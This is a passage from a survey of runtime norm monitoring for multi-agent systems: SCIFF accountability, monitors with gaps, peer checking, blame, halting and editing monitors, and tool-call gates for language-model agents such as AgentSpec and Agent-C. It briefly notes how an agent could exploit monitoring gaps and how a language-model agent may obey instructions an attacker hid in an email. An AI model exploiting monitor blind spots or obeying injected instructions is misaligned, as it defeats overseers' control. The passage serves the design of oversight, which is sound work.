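Monitors can also keep separate records and share only their conclusions. In *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2022), each monitor watches some of the agents and has its own part of the protocol. Suppose two monitors detect the same gap. The first narrows the missing event to e1 or e2, and the second narrows it to e2 or e3. If the first then observes an event that can follow only e2, it rules out e1 and sends that result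 to the second, which rules out e3.

Only some ways of dividing the agents among monitors work. If Alice must write to Bob before Carol writes to Dave, a monitor that observes only Alice and Bob and another that observes only Carol and Dave can't check the order of the two messages. DecAMon, an earlier algorithm by the same researchers, finds the divisions that are safe for a given protocol. The monitors must also detect every gap at the same moment, which requires synchronized clocks. Ancona and colleagues call this a serious limitation.

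Their monitors fill gaps only with events that the protocol permits, which can hide a violation permanently. They give the example of a protocol that allows only event a, repeated forever. If an agent does b and the monitor can't read it, the monitor assumes another a. As long as every later event is an a, nothing will expose the mistake. The probability that such a monitor reports therefore depends on the assumption that the agents behaved properly during the gaps. An agent that could cause gaps at will would benefit from that assumption.

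Chesani and colleagues discuss splitting the work for a different reason, speed. An operator can separate unrelated cases and can also divide the rules among several machines, as long as the overall verdict follows from the verdicts on the parts.

### Who pays for the monitoring

All these remedies require cameras, computation or staff. *Resource-Bounded Norm Monitoring in Multi-Agent Systems* criticizes earlier proposals for often assuming that monitoring is free or that the monitor has unlimited resources, and presents a monitor that selects which resources to deploy. In an open system, it is also unclear who should pay for monitoring. Fines might cover the cost, but an agent that owes a fine can leave and return under another name.

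Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, propose that the agents monitor one another and that users pay for the monitoring through fees. Their example is a website where posts must not be abusive or infringe copyright. An agent pays one token to submit a post. Another agent may volunteer to check the post before it appears, and earns tokens only for finding a violation. If one post in ten breaks the rules, the reward is ten tokens, so a check earns one token on average, the same as the price of a post. Tokens only pass between agents, so the total stays constant. Nobody would bother to check posts if there were too many tokens, and many agents couldn't afford to post if there were too few.

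If violations are accidental, the scheme can catch all of them. Alechina and colleagues prove that, if there are enough agents and they are patient enough, no agent can gain more than a negligible amount by abandoning the strategy of volunteering whenever its tokens run low. In their simulations, 1,000 agents were enough to keep the distribution of tokens stable.

Rewarding checkers for catching bad posts can't eliminate deliberate violations. If checkers caught every bad post, agents would stop submitting them, and checkers would never earn a reward. Checkers would then approve posts without reading them to save effort, which would make bad posts worthwhile again.

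The solution is to check only some of the posts, chosen after submission. If a bad post is worth four times as much to its author as a good one, the system checks three posts out of four. A bad post then succeeds a quarter of the time, so on average it is worth no more than a good one. The designer can make the rate of bad posts as low as desired, but not zero, by raising the reward for finding a violation.

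The scheme relies on conditions that many conversations don't meet. A checker must be able to prove a violation with evidence that others can verify almost instantly, and a third party must be allowed to read the message. The scheme also covers only prohibitions, because if Bob never answers Alice, there is no post for a volunteer to check.

### From free text to events

A logical term such as `inform(phone_number, 5551234)` is already an interpretation of what Bob sent. Translating messages into such terms is simple for TCP, because the standard fixes the format of each message, but the word-processing tutorial needed a special filter for each program. Chesani and colleagues list this "extraction of meaningful events" among the open challenges for compliance monitoring, because systems often record only low-level data and someone must derive from it the events that the rules mention.

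This step is much harder when language-model agents write to each other in ordinary prose. Suppose Bob has sent Alice the number at 12 and writes at 15, "Sorry, that's all I can tell you." A person would probably take this to mean he has nothing to add. A classifier, a program that assigns each message to a type, might label it `refuse(phone_number)`. SCIFF would then report a violation at once, since Bob may not refuse after informing. The classifier must also identify what a message is about and which dialogue it belongs to, and an error in either can change the verdict.

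Some errors don't change the verdict. If Bob sends only one message and the classifier mistakes his refusal for an answer, the verdict is still "compliant", because query-ref accepts both. But even a small error rate makes a misreading likely over a long interaction. If a classifier were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent, it would misread at least one message in about 87% of 200-message auctions.

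When violations are rare, most alarms can be false even if the classifier is fairly accurate. Suppose that one message in 1,000 is forbidden, and that the classifier recognizes 95% of the forbidden messages but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 messages it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 999, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real. An operator would have to measure the actual rates on hand-labelled messages from the same kind of conversation. SCIFF's proofs of soundness and completeness do not cover these rates, because the proofs begin with the logical terms.

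The methods for incomplete records can help when the classifier is unsure about a message. The sender, receiver and time are usually still known, and only the content is in doubt. Ancona and colleagues allow for partial gaps of this kind, which leave fewer possibilities than a complete gap. With SCIFF, the monitor could record an event of unknown type and return a conditional verdict, but it couldn't do this often because events without names slow SCIFF down so much.

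Alternatively, the designer can replace the rule with one that is easier to check. Alechina and colleagues consider a university rule that lecturers must return feedback to students by a deadline. A monitor can't easily check whether a message contains proper feedback, but it can easily check that the message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text for each part of the work. Unlike the adjusted speed limit, this substitute can err in both directions. A lecturer could pass by padding the message, and another could fail with brief but useful comments.

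The protocol can also require each agent to attach a formal label to its text. Bob would label his message at 15 as a comment or a refusal, and the monitor would read only the label. The monitor would then need no classifier, and Bob would be answerable for his choice of label, much as social semantics holds an agent to the public meaning of a message whatever it privately intended. But Bob could label a message as an answer and write in it that he won't give the number. A monitor that reads only labels would count him as compliant, and detecting the mismatch would again require interpreting the text.

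## When a rule is broken, which agent is responsible?

Even with a complete and accurate record, a monitor may prove that a history breaks the rules without being able to identify the agent at fault. Torroni and colleagues note that expectations describe events regardless of who is responsible for them. An expected message has a sender, so a missing message can identify the agent at fault. It does in query-ref, because only Bob could have sent the number or the refusal. The difficulty arises when one set of expectations is unmet because Bob did not send a message, and another is unmet because someone else did not.

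Gavanelli and colleagues start from the idea in moral philosophy that an agent held accountable bears the burden of proof, so it is to blame unless it can give a reasonable excuse. They define what counts as an excuse in SCIFF.

### Accountable and indicted agents

If a history violates the protocol, no set of expectations both satisfies the rules and matches the events. There may still be a consistent set that satisfies the rules and fails only because the agents did not fulfil all of its expectations. Gavanelli and colleagues call such a set a violation answer. It describes one way the agents could have complied, and its unfulfilled expectations show where they departed from it.

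An agent is accountable if at least one violation answer contains an unfulfilled expectation about that agent's actions. The agent can clear itself by citing another violation answer in which every unfulfilled expectation concerns someone else. If no such answer exists, it is an indicted agent.

The earlier example in which John sends Bob the message "forbid" shows the difference. Its rule, without times, is:

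```
H(tell(alice, bob, a1))
→ E(tell(bob, alice, a2)) ∧ EN(tell(Z, bob, forbid))
∨ E(tell(bob, alice, a3))
```

Alice sends a1, and John sends "forbid". The outcome then depends on Bob:

| Bob's reply | Who broke the first alternative? | Who broke the second? | Indicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Bob and John | Bob | Bob |
| a2 | John | Bob | Nobody |
| a3 | Bob and John | Nobody | Nobody, since the history complies |

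If Bob stays silent, both he and John are accountable. Only John can clear himself with the second alternative, because a reply of a3 would have made the history compliant despite his message.

Bob might protest that nothing would have gone wrong if Alice had not sent a1. Under the definitions, this does not excuse him, because no rule discourages Alice from sending a1. Gavanelli and colleagues suggest that a designer who wants to make her liable could add an alternative in which she does not send it. That would make Alice accountable, but it would also let Bob avoid blame. If he stayed silent, he could point to the new alternative, which only Alice broke, and she could point to one that only Bob broke, so nobody would be indicted.

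The same thing happens under the original rule if Bob replies a2. John points to the second alternative and Bob to the first, so each has a valid excuse even though the history breaks the rule. Gavanelli and colleagues regard this as a defect in the protocol. They call a protocol accountable if every history that violates it has at least one indicted agent.

### Two agents that must agree

Their clearest example of a protocol that fails this test requires Bob and John to give Alice the same reply:

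```
H(tell(alice, bob, ask))
→ E(tell(bob, alice, yes)) ∧ E(tell(john, alice, yes))
∨ E(tell(bob, alice, no)) ∧ E(tell(john, alice, no))
```

Suppose Bob says yes and John says no. The first alternative is missing only a yes from John, and the second is missing only a no from Bob. Each can therefore say that the other should have agreed with him, and the rule supports both claims.

The problem appears only once both have replied. If neither replies, both are indicted. If Bob says yes and John stays silent, John is indicted, because both alternatives require a reply from him.

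Removing the "or" doesn't help. The designer could write a single alternative in which both agents send the same unknown `Reply`, but SCIFF would still have to consider Bob's answer and John's answer as possible values. The designer could also split the rule in two, so that an expected reply from Bob creates an expectation of the same reply from John, but the second rule would then depend on what Bob should say, which is in dispute.

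A rule that depends on what Bob actually said would settle it:

`H(tell(bob, alice, Reply)) → E(tell(john, alice, Reply))`

If the replies differ, John is now at fault, even if he answered first. The designer has decided that Bob leads and John follows, a choice the original rule left open.

### A condition that guarantees a culprit

Gavanelli and colleagues identify a class of protocols in which this kind of dispute cannot occur. They call a protocol consequential if each of its rules meets three conditions:

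- The body depends only on events, missing events, arithmetic and background facts, and never on expectations.
- Every expectation in the head concerns the actions of one agent.
- That agent appears in one of the events that trigger the rule.

If the protocol has a goal, its expectations must also concern a single agent. Query-ref qualifies because both its rules place their expectations on the replier, who appears in the triggering message. The same-reply rule does not qualify, because its head concerns both Bob and John.

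Their theorem states that every consequential protocol is accountable. This is because, when a history violates such a protocol, the events alone determine which rules apply, so every violation answer has to satisfy the same rules. Each rule concerns one known agent, so one can sort the rules by agent. Expectations about Bob's messages can't contradict expectations about John's, because each message has only one sender.

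If every agent had fulfilled a consistent choice of alternatives from its own rules, those choices together would produce a set of expectations that made the whole history compliant. The history isn't compliant, so at least one agent fulfilled no such choice. Every violation answer then contains an unfulfilled expectation about that agent, so it can't clear itself of responsibility.

The proof assumes that a violation answer exists, but contradictory rules may not have one. An example is the earlier pair of orders to Yves, to start and to stop, which he could not have obeyed together. Both rules meet the conditions because they concern only Yves, who receives both orders, but the definitions don't determine who is responsible.

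A protocol can also be accountable without being consequential. Suppose Alice requests a task that either Bob or John should do:

`H(tell(alice, bob, request)) → E(do(bob, alice, task)) ∨ E(do(john, alice, task))`

If nobody does it, each can point to the other. Gavanelli and colleagues then make Bob the senior agent, with the right to delegate:

```
H(tell(alice, bob, request))
→ E(do(bob, alice, task)) ∨ E(tell(bob, john, delegate))

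H(tell(bob, john, delegate)) → E(do(john, alice, task))
```

If nobody acts after Alice's request, Bob is indicted, because he neither did the task nor delegated it. If he delegates the task and John does nothing, John is indicted. The protocol is now accountable but not consequential, because it still contains the original rule about both agents.

Research on collective decisions has a similar result about "responsibility gaps", which are outcomes for which no single agent is responsible. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, proved that when the agents have perfect information, a decision procedure has no gap if and only if it is an "elected dictatorship" (roughly, a process that gives one agent the final say). They study decisions rather than breaches of protocol, but delegation removes the gap in a comparable way, because Bob's choice determines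 who has to act.

### Searching for a history without a culprit

Gavanelli and colleagues checked 11 previously published SCIFF protocols. Nine were consequential, including query-ref, NetBill and Needham-Schroeder, although nobody had designed them to be. The other two, a sealed-bid auction and an English auction, were not. As the delegation example shows, a protocol can be accountable without being consequential, so the researchers built a tool to look for a counterexample.

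The tool generates histories with no events, then one event, then two, and so on. For each history that violates the protocol, it computes all the violation answers and checks whether the same agent is responsible in every answer. If no agent is, the tool stops and returns the history. It uses a variant of g-SCIFF, whose histories can contain variables.

For the same-reply rule, the tool needs only two histories of length one: one with Alice's question and one with any other event. It finds no problem in histories of one or two events. At length three, it generates a history in which Alice asks her question, Bob replies yes, and John replies with anything other than yes. This history has no indicted agent, so the protocol is not accountable.

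The sealed-bid and English auctions each failed after two events. In the sealed-bid auction, the rule at fault requires that after a bid, either another agent bids more or the auctioneer declares the first bid the winner. In the counterexample, the auctioneer opens the auction, one bid arrives, and nothing else happens. The auctioneer ought to have declared a winner, but under the rule it can point out that another agent could have bid more. The designer fixed this by adding a rule that the auctioneer must declare some winner whenever there has been a bid.

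The tool took 48 milliseconds to find the sealed-bid counterexample on a 2.4 GHz Core i5 processor, with three agents. Checking the corrected auction took much longer:

| Events in the history | Time for the corrected auction |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 seconds |
| 3 | 3.7 seconds |
| 4 | 335 seconds |
| 5 | Unfinished after 1,000 seconds |

One counterexample refutes a protocol's accountability, but no number of successful checks can prove it in general, because a longer history might still fail. The search could cover all of a protocol's histories only if they have a maximum length, and even then SCIFF might not terminate on one of them. The corrected auction passed for histories of up to four events, but a history with an opening, two bids and an answer to each bidder already has five.

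The search also grows very quickly. If the rules contain only events in their bodies and only positive expectations in their heads, the number of histories with n events is at most proportional to

`A^n × 2^(n(H + nE))`

where A is the number of agents, and H and E are the numbers of event conditions and expectations in the rules. The exponent contains n², so each added event multiplies the bound by more than the last one did. The tool also excludes rules about missing events. The theorem has neither limitation, so a designer who can make every rule consequential doesn't need the search.

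### When the rule names a debtor

Commitments avoid the original difficulty because each one has a debtor. Gavanelli and colleagues suggest that an expectation can loosely be read the same way, where the agent expected to act is the debtor and the society is the creditor. But with commitments, the designer must choose the debtor in advance. To write the same-reply rule, the designer would have to decide whether John owes Alice a reply that matches Bob's, or Bob owes her one that matches John's.

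Knowing which agent is the debtor of a broken commitment doesn't always tell us what went wrong. *Diagnosing Commitments* (Kafalı and Torroni, 2011) describes a bank that promises a client a credit card within seven days of a request. Once the bank confirms the request, an office has three days to print the card, and a courier then has three days to deliver it.

The client applies on day 1, so the card is due by day 8. The bank confirms on day 4, and the office prints the card on day 7. On day 9 the card still hasn't arrived. The office met its deadline, and the courier, who has the card, has until day 10 to deliver it. The bank is the debtor to the client, and here it also caused the delay, because it had to confirm by day 2 to be sure of delivery by day 8.

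If the bank had confirmed on day 2 and the office had taken until day 7, the bank would have broken the same promise to the client, but the office would have caused the delay. Kafalı and Torroni therefore start from the broken commitment and trace its links to other commitments to find the one that caused the violation. In a later paper, *Exception diagnosis in multiagent contract executions* (2012), they add the possibility that nobody misbehaved and the two agents understood the same commitment differently. For example, a client might count the seven days from the request, while the bank counts them from its confirmation.

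### Breach, cause and blame

The bank example suggests a broader objection to the SCIFF definitions. An indictment shows only that an agent failed to do what the rules expected of it, which does not establish that the agent caused a bad outcome or deserves blame.

The agent held responsible may not be the one that misbehaved. NetBill passes the test for accountability, but under its backward rule about quotes, the customer is held responsible when a merchant sends an unrequested quote. Rewriting the rule as a ban on such quotes would make the merchant responsible, but SCIFF would then detect the violation only when the history closed.

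An agent can also be indicted under the delegation rules even if it did no harm. If John does the task before Bob delegates it, Alice gets what she asked for, but Bob is indicted because he has neither done the task nor delegated it.

In *Program Actions as Actual Causes*, Datta, Garg and colleagues (2015) use the film *Flight* to illustrate the difference between breaking a rule and causing harm. A pilot breaks the rules by drinking and taking cocaine before a flight, but the plane goes into a dive because the maintenance staff have not replaced a worn part. Datta and colleagues suggest that the pilot might lose his licence, while the people who caused a fatal crash might go to prison.

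Datta and colleagues' main example is a login protocol. A user asks three notaries whether a server's key is genuine, and accepts it if at least two say yes. All three falsely vouch for an attacker's key, and the attacker gets into the user's account. If a rule required notaries to answer correctly, all three would have broken it. But the attack would still have succeeded if any one of them had answered correctly, because the other two would have formed a majority. Under Datta and colleagues' definition, the attack has three separate joint causes, each involving a different pair of notaries.

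Finding the cause of a violation requires working out what would have happened if some agents had acted differently. Datta and colleagues conclude that a log alone can't justify holding a party accountable, and their method uses both the log and the programs that the agents ran. A monitor in an open society doesn't have those programs. SCIFF can be used to check which changes would have satisfied the rules, but not how the other agents would have responded to those changes.

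Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, try to supply the missing information by signing every message and rerunning the agents. They report four findings separately: which duties applied, who breached them, whether the breach made a difference, and what harm resulted. For causation, they use a degree of responsibility:

`1 / (|X| + |W|)`

Here X is a smallest set of actions whose change would have prevented the outcome, and W is a set of other actions that the calculation holds fixed. The formula gives each notary a degree of ½, because correcting any two of the false answers would have stopped the attack. The degrees can add up to more than 1, here 1½, because they are not shares of a total.

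Du and Chen also show why causation alone is a poor basis for blame. Suppose John decides to do damage only if Bob sends Alice a phone number. Bob's harmless message then becomes a full cause of the damage. In their system, an agent is culpable only if it both breached a duty and made a difference, so John's scheme can't make Bob culpable. The proof requires that the agents can be rerun exactly, that they influence one another only through recorded messages, and that nobody steals a signing key. Few open societies could guarantee the first two. Still, the result gives checkers like SCIFF a clear role in establishing the breach.

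Harm can also occur without any breach. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some outcomes have no single point of failure, because a group can behave in ways that none of its members does alone. If every agent followed the rules, SCIFF would report compliance and flag no agent, however harmful the outcome.

Whether an agent deserves blame depends on more than whether it broke a rule and caused the violation. Datta and colleagues mention intention and foresight, neither of which appears in a record of messages. Under Gavanelli and colleagues' definitions, an agent is excused only if there is a violation answer in which it did nothing wrong. Bob can't plead that his network failed or that he misunderstood the question.

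*Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) describes a fuller process that would allow such pleas. An agent first gives an account of its conduct. The agent that asked for the account can then question it before reaching a judgement, which may lead to a remedy or a better procedure instead of a punishment. An indictment is more useful as the start of that process than as its result, because it identifies an agent that has something to explain.

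### Explaining a sanction

An agent that has been sanctioned may want an explanation too. A sanction doesn't always show that its target broke a rule, since it may be a mistake or an act of revenge. In *Constraint-driven abductive explanations as a mechanism for reflective normative reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 *International Workshop on Coordination, Organizations, Institutions, Norms and Ethics* (COINE), Lloyd and Lewis use abduction to work out what could have justified the sanction.

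Lloyd and Lewis extend the Abductive Event Calculus, Murray Shanahan's method for reasoning backwards from a fact to the events that could have produced it. In Shanahan's example of a chemical plant, the method can explain why a tank is empty by assuming that someone drained it, but it can't explain why they did. Lloyd and Lewis let the designer give each event preconditions, which may be facts or earlier events. The program must establish these before using them to explain the event.

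Their social example concerns rubbish bins. Residents put their bins out for collection and should bring them back in afterwards. Following the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri, Lloyd and Lewis represent this norm with two expectations, that most residents do bring their bins in and that residents think one ought to. These are beliefs about people, unlike SCIFF's expectations about events. A sanction has similar expectations of its own and two further preconditions:

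```
precondition(sanction, trash_collected)
precondition(sanction, nor_exp(get_bin_in))
```

The rubbish must have been collected, and there must be a belief that residents ought to bring their bins in. When asked why a sanction occurred, the program returns two explanations. In one, the resident put the bin out, the collectors emptied it, and the sanction followed while the norm was in force. In the other, the sanction happened with nothing to justify it. Lloyd and Lewis deliberately keep the second explanation because it could prompt an agent to look for a norm it doesn't know about.

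The printed preconditions don't require the bin to still be outside. Unless another rule makes `trash_collected` false when the resident brings the bin in, the justification would be the same for a resident who brought it in promptly as for one who left it out. The explanation shows that the norm applied, but showing a breach would require a separate condition.

The method also can't choose between the two explanations, and Lloyd and Lewis leave that to future work. Their example has a single agent with complete information and no disagreement about the norms. A resident whose neighbour wrongly believed that the bin was still out would need an explanation based on the neighbour's beliefs. Lloyd and Lewis modelled such differences in perspective in earlier work but have not yet combined that work with this method. If the program finds no explanation, it can't revise its rules to include the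 missing norm.

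## Which behaviour can be enforced, and which can only be expected?

A sanction follows a violation, so it can't prevent it. SCIFF's designers assumed that nobody could prevent violations. Chesani explains that they chose the word "expectation" to stress that observations "cannot be enforced, but only expected" to turn out as one would like. The society can state what it would like Bob to send and check whether he sent it.

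Unlike a monitor that only reads messages, a gateway that Bob's messages must pass through to reach Alice can discard one of them or send one that Bob never wrote. Security researchers have worked out fairly exactly which rules such a gateway can enforce.

### Reporting, sanctioning and preventing

Suppose Bob has given Alice the phone number and then tries to refuse it. The society can let the refusal through and either report it, as SCIFF does, or sanction Bob, for example with a fine. It can also block the message so that Alice never receives it. Researchers call this regimentation, which means making a forbidden action impossible.

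Sanctions need rules of their own. In the lecture slides *Norms and Organizations*, Singh (2025) writes one as a commitment. A health provider shares a patient's data with outside parties, who must not forward it. If they forward it more than twice for the same disclosure within 365 days of the patient signing up, the provider is committed to the patient to sanction them within ten days. The provider can break that commitment too, so someone has to monitor the sanction as well as the violation.

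Singh calls the threat of expulsion an organization's main hold over its members. The threat works only if someone controls entry, because an expelled agent can rejoin a fully open society. Chesani describes "semi-open" societies, in which a gatekeeper agent considers each application and could turn away an agent that the society had expelled.

Researchers usually credit Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot's 1993 chapter *On the Characterisation of Law and Computer Systems* with the distinction between preventing violations and allowing for them. *Normative Systems*, a later paper on the policies of information systems, quotes their general position, which puts law, computer systems and other organizations in the same category. Jones and Sergot argued that a designer needs deontic logic when the difference between what ought to happen and what does happen matters. If software makes every violation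 impossible, the two never differ, and an ordinary description of the system's behaviour is enough.

Electronic institutions are the clearest case of regimentation among agents. Their members communicate through the institution's software, which passes on a message only if the rules permit that agent to send it at that stage. In a sealed-bid auction run this way, a late bid would never reach the auctioneer, whereas SCIFF would record the bid and report a violation. Bench-Capon's *Transition Systems for Designing and Reasoning about Norms* observes that agent-based methods often rely heavily on software that prevents violations, and it also considers sanctions and rewards.

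### Monitors that can only halt

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most operating-system protections work this way. He proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are properties whose violations always show up in a finite record of the program's execution.

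The proof starts from what the monitor can observe. It observes a single run, so whether a run satisfies the policy has to depend on that run alone. This excludes rules about leaking information, because whether Bob's messages reveal a secret depends on what he would have sent if the secret had been different. The monitor also can't observe later steps. If the record so far breaks the policy, the monitor has to stop the program even if a later step would have restored compliance, since the program might end before taking that step. Finally, the monitor has to reject any run that breaks the policy within a finite time. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

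In Schneider's example from electronic commerce, a monitor can stop a seller who has been paid from doing anything except providing the service. It can't make the seller provide the service, because the seller may do nothing, and halting an idle seller doesn't help the customer.

Some safety properties are also unenforceable. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A finite record can prove a violation, but the monitor cannot prevent one because it cannot stop time. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by stopping the program before it reaches the limit.

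Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), turned this observation into a general theory. They divide events into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as the ticks of a clock. One of their examples forbids logging in for three time units after a failure. A monitor can enforce that rule because it can block logins, even though it can't prevent failures. Another requires a delivery within three time units of a request, which no halting monitor can enforce. After a request and three ticks without a delivery, the record still complies, so the monitor has to accept it. The fourth tick then breaks the rule, and the monitor can't block a tick.

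The same argument applies to Bob's deadline, because his silence becomes a violation only through the passage of time. Halting Bob at time 19 would only ensure that he stays silent.

Basin and colleagues also asked whether a program could classify policies automatically. If a finite automaton can express a policy, a program can decide whether a halting monitor could enforce it and, if so, construct the monitor. The decision problem is PSPACE-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. For policies expressed as context-free languages, which can involve counting an unlimited number of pending items, they proved that no general method exists.

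### Monitors that can edit

A gateway doesn't have to halt anyone. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, treat a monitor as an editor that receives the actions a program attempts and outputs the actions that take effect. They define four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions and let the program continue.
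- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions of its own.
- An edit automaton can do all of these.

They judge these monitors by soundness and transparency. A monitor is sound if everything it outputs obeys the policy, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeyed the policy. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a monitor that outputs nothing breaks few rules. For example, a gateway could guarantee that Bob never misses a deadline by discarding every question Alice sends him.

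Their example of insertion concerns San Francisco's cable cars. Passengers must show a ticket to the driver or the conductor, either before or after boarding. A halting monitor cannot enforce this rule. If it lets passengers board before showing a ticket, they may never show one. If it stops them, it also stops honest passengers who would have shown a ticket a moment later. An insertion automaton can insert the action of showing the driver a ticket just before the passenger boards. Showing the ticket again later is harmless.

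Suppression helps when an action is both suspect and unnecessary. In another example, users must log in with authentication, and the monitor drops unauthenticated logins. If an authenticated login follows, the user loses nothing, because the two logins together would have had the same effect as the second alone.

Both examples depend on treating two different sequences as equivalent. Ligatti and colleagues proved that without this freedom, a monitor that must let each action of a valid run through before it sees the next can enforce only safety properties, even if it can insert and suppress actions. Their result applies to programs that may attempt any sequence of actions.

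Holding a message back works only if the other agent will continue without it, and agents often wait for each other. Suppose a gateway held Alice's NetBill payment until Bob sent the receipt with the decryption key. She would keep her money if he never sent it. But Bob sends the receipt only after the payment has gone through, so even an honest purchase would stall.

### The phone protocol at a gateway

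The table compares a monitor that can only halt Bob with a gateway that carries all the messages between him and Alice.

| What Bob should do | Halting monitor | Editing gateway |
|---|---|---|
| Not refuse after giving the number | Can enforce it by halting him first | Can enforce it by dropping the refusal |
| Inform or refuse before time 20 | Cannot enforce it | Can send a refusal for him at 19 |
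| Give the correct number | Cannot enforce it | Can enforce it only if it knows the number |

The ban on refusing is the easy case to enforce. If Bob informs Alice at 12 and tries to refuse at 15, the gateway discards the refusal. An answer that follows a refusal also breaks the published ban, so the gateway must drop that too. It therefore lets through whichever kind of reply Bob sends first.

The default refusal can cause the gateway to discard useful answers. If Bob has said nothing by 19, the gateway refuses on his behalf, and Alice gets a reply in time. If he then sends the number at 21, the gateway must discard it, although Alice would probably rather have a late answer than none. The gateway must also discard an answer that arrives on time at 19 if it has just sent the refusal. A designer could avoid this second problem by giving Bob until 18 and reserving 19 for the gateway, but Bob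 would then have one less unit of time to answer.

The gateway must also be able to send messages as Bob. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor can't insert an action that requires data it lacks, such as a password or a secret key. If agents sign their messages, the gateway can't produce a refusal that Alice would accept as Bob's. The designer could instead add a third alternative to the rule, a message in which the gateway reports in its own name that Bob did not reply.

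That version is also more honest, because a forged refusal would make the history at Alice's end pass SCIFF's compliance check and would hide Bob's silence. An operator who wants to know which agents are unreliable has to record what enters the gateway as well as what leaves it.

The gateway's default reply must follow the rest of the protocol. Under the corrected rule, which requires a reply after the question, the gateway can't refuse on Bob's behalf if he gave Alice the number before she asked. It could comply by sending her a copy of his earlier message.

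None of this ensures that Bob gives Alice the right number. A gateway with its own directory could check his number against it, but then Alice could have asked the gateway instead. When only Bob knows the number, the society has to expect a truthful answer and deal with him afterwards if the number turns out to be wrong.

### Reasons to leave rules breakable

Singh's slides define a norm as a legitimate expectation between two parties and add that it "must be violable". His example is a car insurer that requires approval for any replacement part costing more than 500 dollars. The insurer could give mechanics an ordering program that blocks such orders until approval arrives, but a mechanic may need the part urgently. If the mechanic instead commits to the insurer to get approval, the mechanic can still order the part without it, and the insurer can see the breach and demand an explanation.

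Designers could write an exception for emergencies into the rule, but they can only write the exceptions they think of. The program would also need a test for what counts as an emergency, and a mechanic in a hurry will be tempted to tick the emergency box every time. For a part that costs 600 dollars, an audit afterwards seems better.

Singh also appeals to autonomy. The people and firms behind the agents may choose their actions by any policy they like, and may deliberately build an agent that breaks a rule in some situations. A firm might prefer to deliver late and pay a penalty if meeting the deadline would cost more. Software that makes lateness impossible removes that choice, even where both parties would have accepted the penalty. One can object that firms join an electronic institution voluntarily, knowing its restrictions, but this objection is weaker if the institution is the only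 market.

Conflicting rules create a different problem. Yves, the agent whom Thomas told to start and David told to stop, must both pass and not pass. If the rules are breakable, Yves can obey the more important order and answer for ignoring the other. A gateway that enforced both rules would have no acceptable output once Yves had received both orders. Schneider shows that monitors working in tandem enforce all their policies at once, but he also notes that a stricter policy may rule out acceptable behaviour, and that the strictest policy permits nothing. The gateway could intercept the second order before Yves heard it, but it would then determine which superior's order took effect. Designers can look for such conflicts in advance, but they are less likely to find them when the rules come from several organizations.

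Blocking also makes the monitor's mistakes more serious. If the monitor misreads a harmless message, someone can check a false report and withdraw it, but a block may stop an important message from being delivered.

### Reasons to block

Sanctions suit harms that someone can repair. Ligatti and colleagues observe that once a program has opened a restricted file, there is no way to "un-access" it. Similarly, an agent can't take back a secret it has told a stranger, though a fine may deter the next agent from telling one.

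Blocking an action can also do irreversible harm, as when it delays an urgent medicine. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) argue in *AgentSpec* that the right restriction depends on the setting. Their example is an agent that adjusts doses by itself, which may be unsafe in a hospital that requires strict human oversight but acceptable in a research laboratory that wants to speed up its trials. A designer therefore has to compare the harm from a wrong action with the harm from a wrongly blocked one, and both harms may be irreversible.

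The other argument for blocking is that sanctions don't deter every agent. A sanction works on an agent that values its money, reputation or membership and can foresee the penalty. It doesn't deter agents that return under a new name. It also doesn't deter a language-model agent that follows an instruction an attacker has hidden in an email, because that agent may not recognise that it is breaking a rule.

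One can instead sanction the owner, who has something to lose and can repair or replace the agent. But owners can't always change the agents they run. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) concerns agents that support military staff work. The buyers can't retrain the models, which they receive as finished components and which the vendors update on their own schedule. But they can control the interface between the agent and the systems it acts on.

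Blocking a forbidden act is therefore most justified when the act is easy to recognize, its harm is permanent, and the agent responsible cannot be penalized. Much of the recent work on language-model agents concerns such acts.

### Gates for language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on the world mainly through tool calls, which are requests to run a particular function, such as looking up an order or issuing a refund. The firm that deploys the agent also runs the software that carries out these calls, so it can check each call before it runs and block it if necessary. Because the calls have a fixed format, this check doesn't require interpreting prose.

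Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec, a language for such gates. A rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response. This one, without its name, covers bank transfers:

```
trigger Transfer
check   !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
```

If the agent is about to transfer money to someone outside the user's family, the gate pauses and prompts the user to confirm. The other standard responses are to stop the agent, run a predefined action, or have a language model re-examine the situation. Stopping the agent corresponds to halting, and running a predefined action corresponds to inserting. Asking the user is a compromise that suits Singh's mechanic, since the rule blocks the act until a person makes an exception.

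In tests with handwritten rules, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by agents that write and run code, on prompts covering 25 types of vulnerability. It also eliminated all the hazardous actions of simulated household robots and kept self-driving cars within the law in every scenario tested. The checks took milliseconds. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the robots, 95.56% of what the rules flagged was hazardous, but they caught only 70.96% of the hazards.

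### Agent-C

Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, present Agent-C, whose rules can relate a tool call to earlier and later ones. A slightly shortened rule for an online shop reads:

```
Before(get_order_details(order_id = o), True,
       f: find_user_id_by_email(email = .*),
       state(order_belongs_to(o)) == output(f))
```

Before the agent looks up an order, it must have identified the user by email, and the order must belong to that user. `True` means the rule applies to every order. In SCIFF's terms, this is a backward constraint with one addition. `state` reads the shop's database, so the rule can use facts that no message contains. `After` works like a forward rule and can require, for example, that the agent close every file it opens. The predicates can specify the sequence of calls but can't set deadlines.

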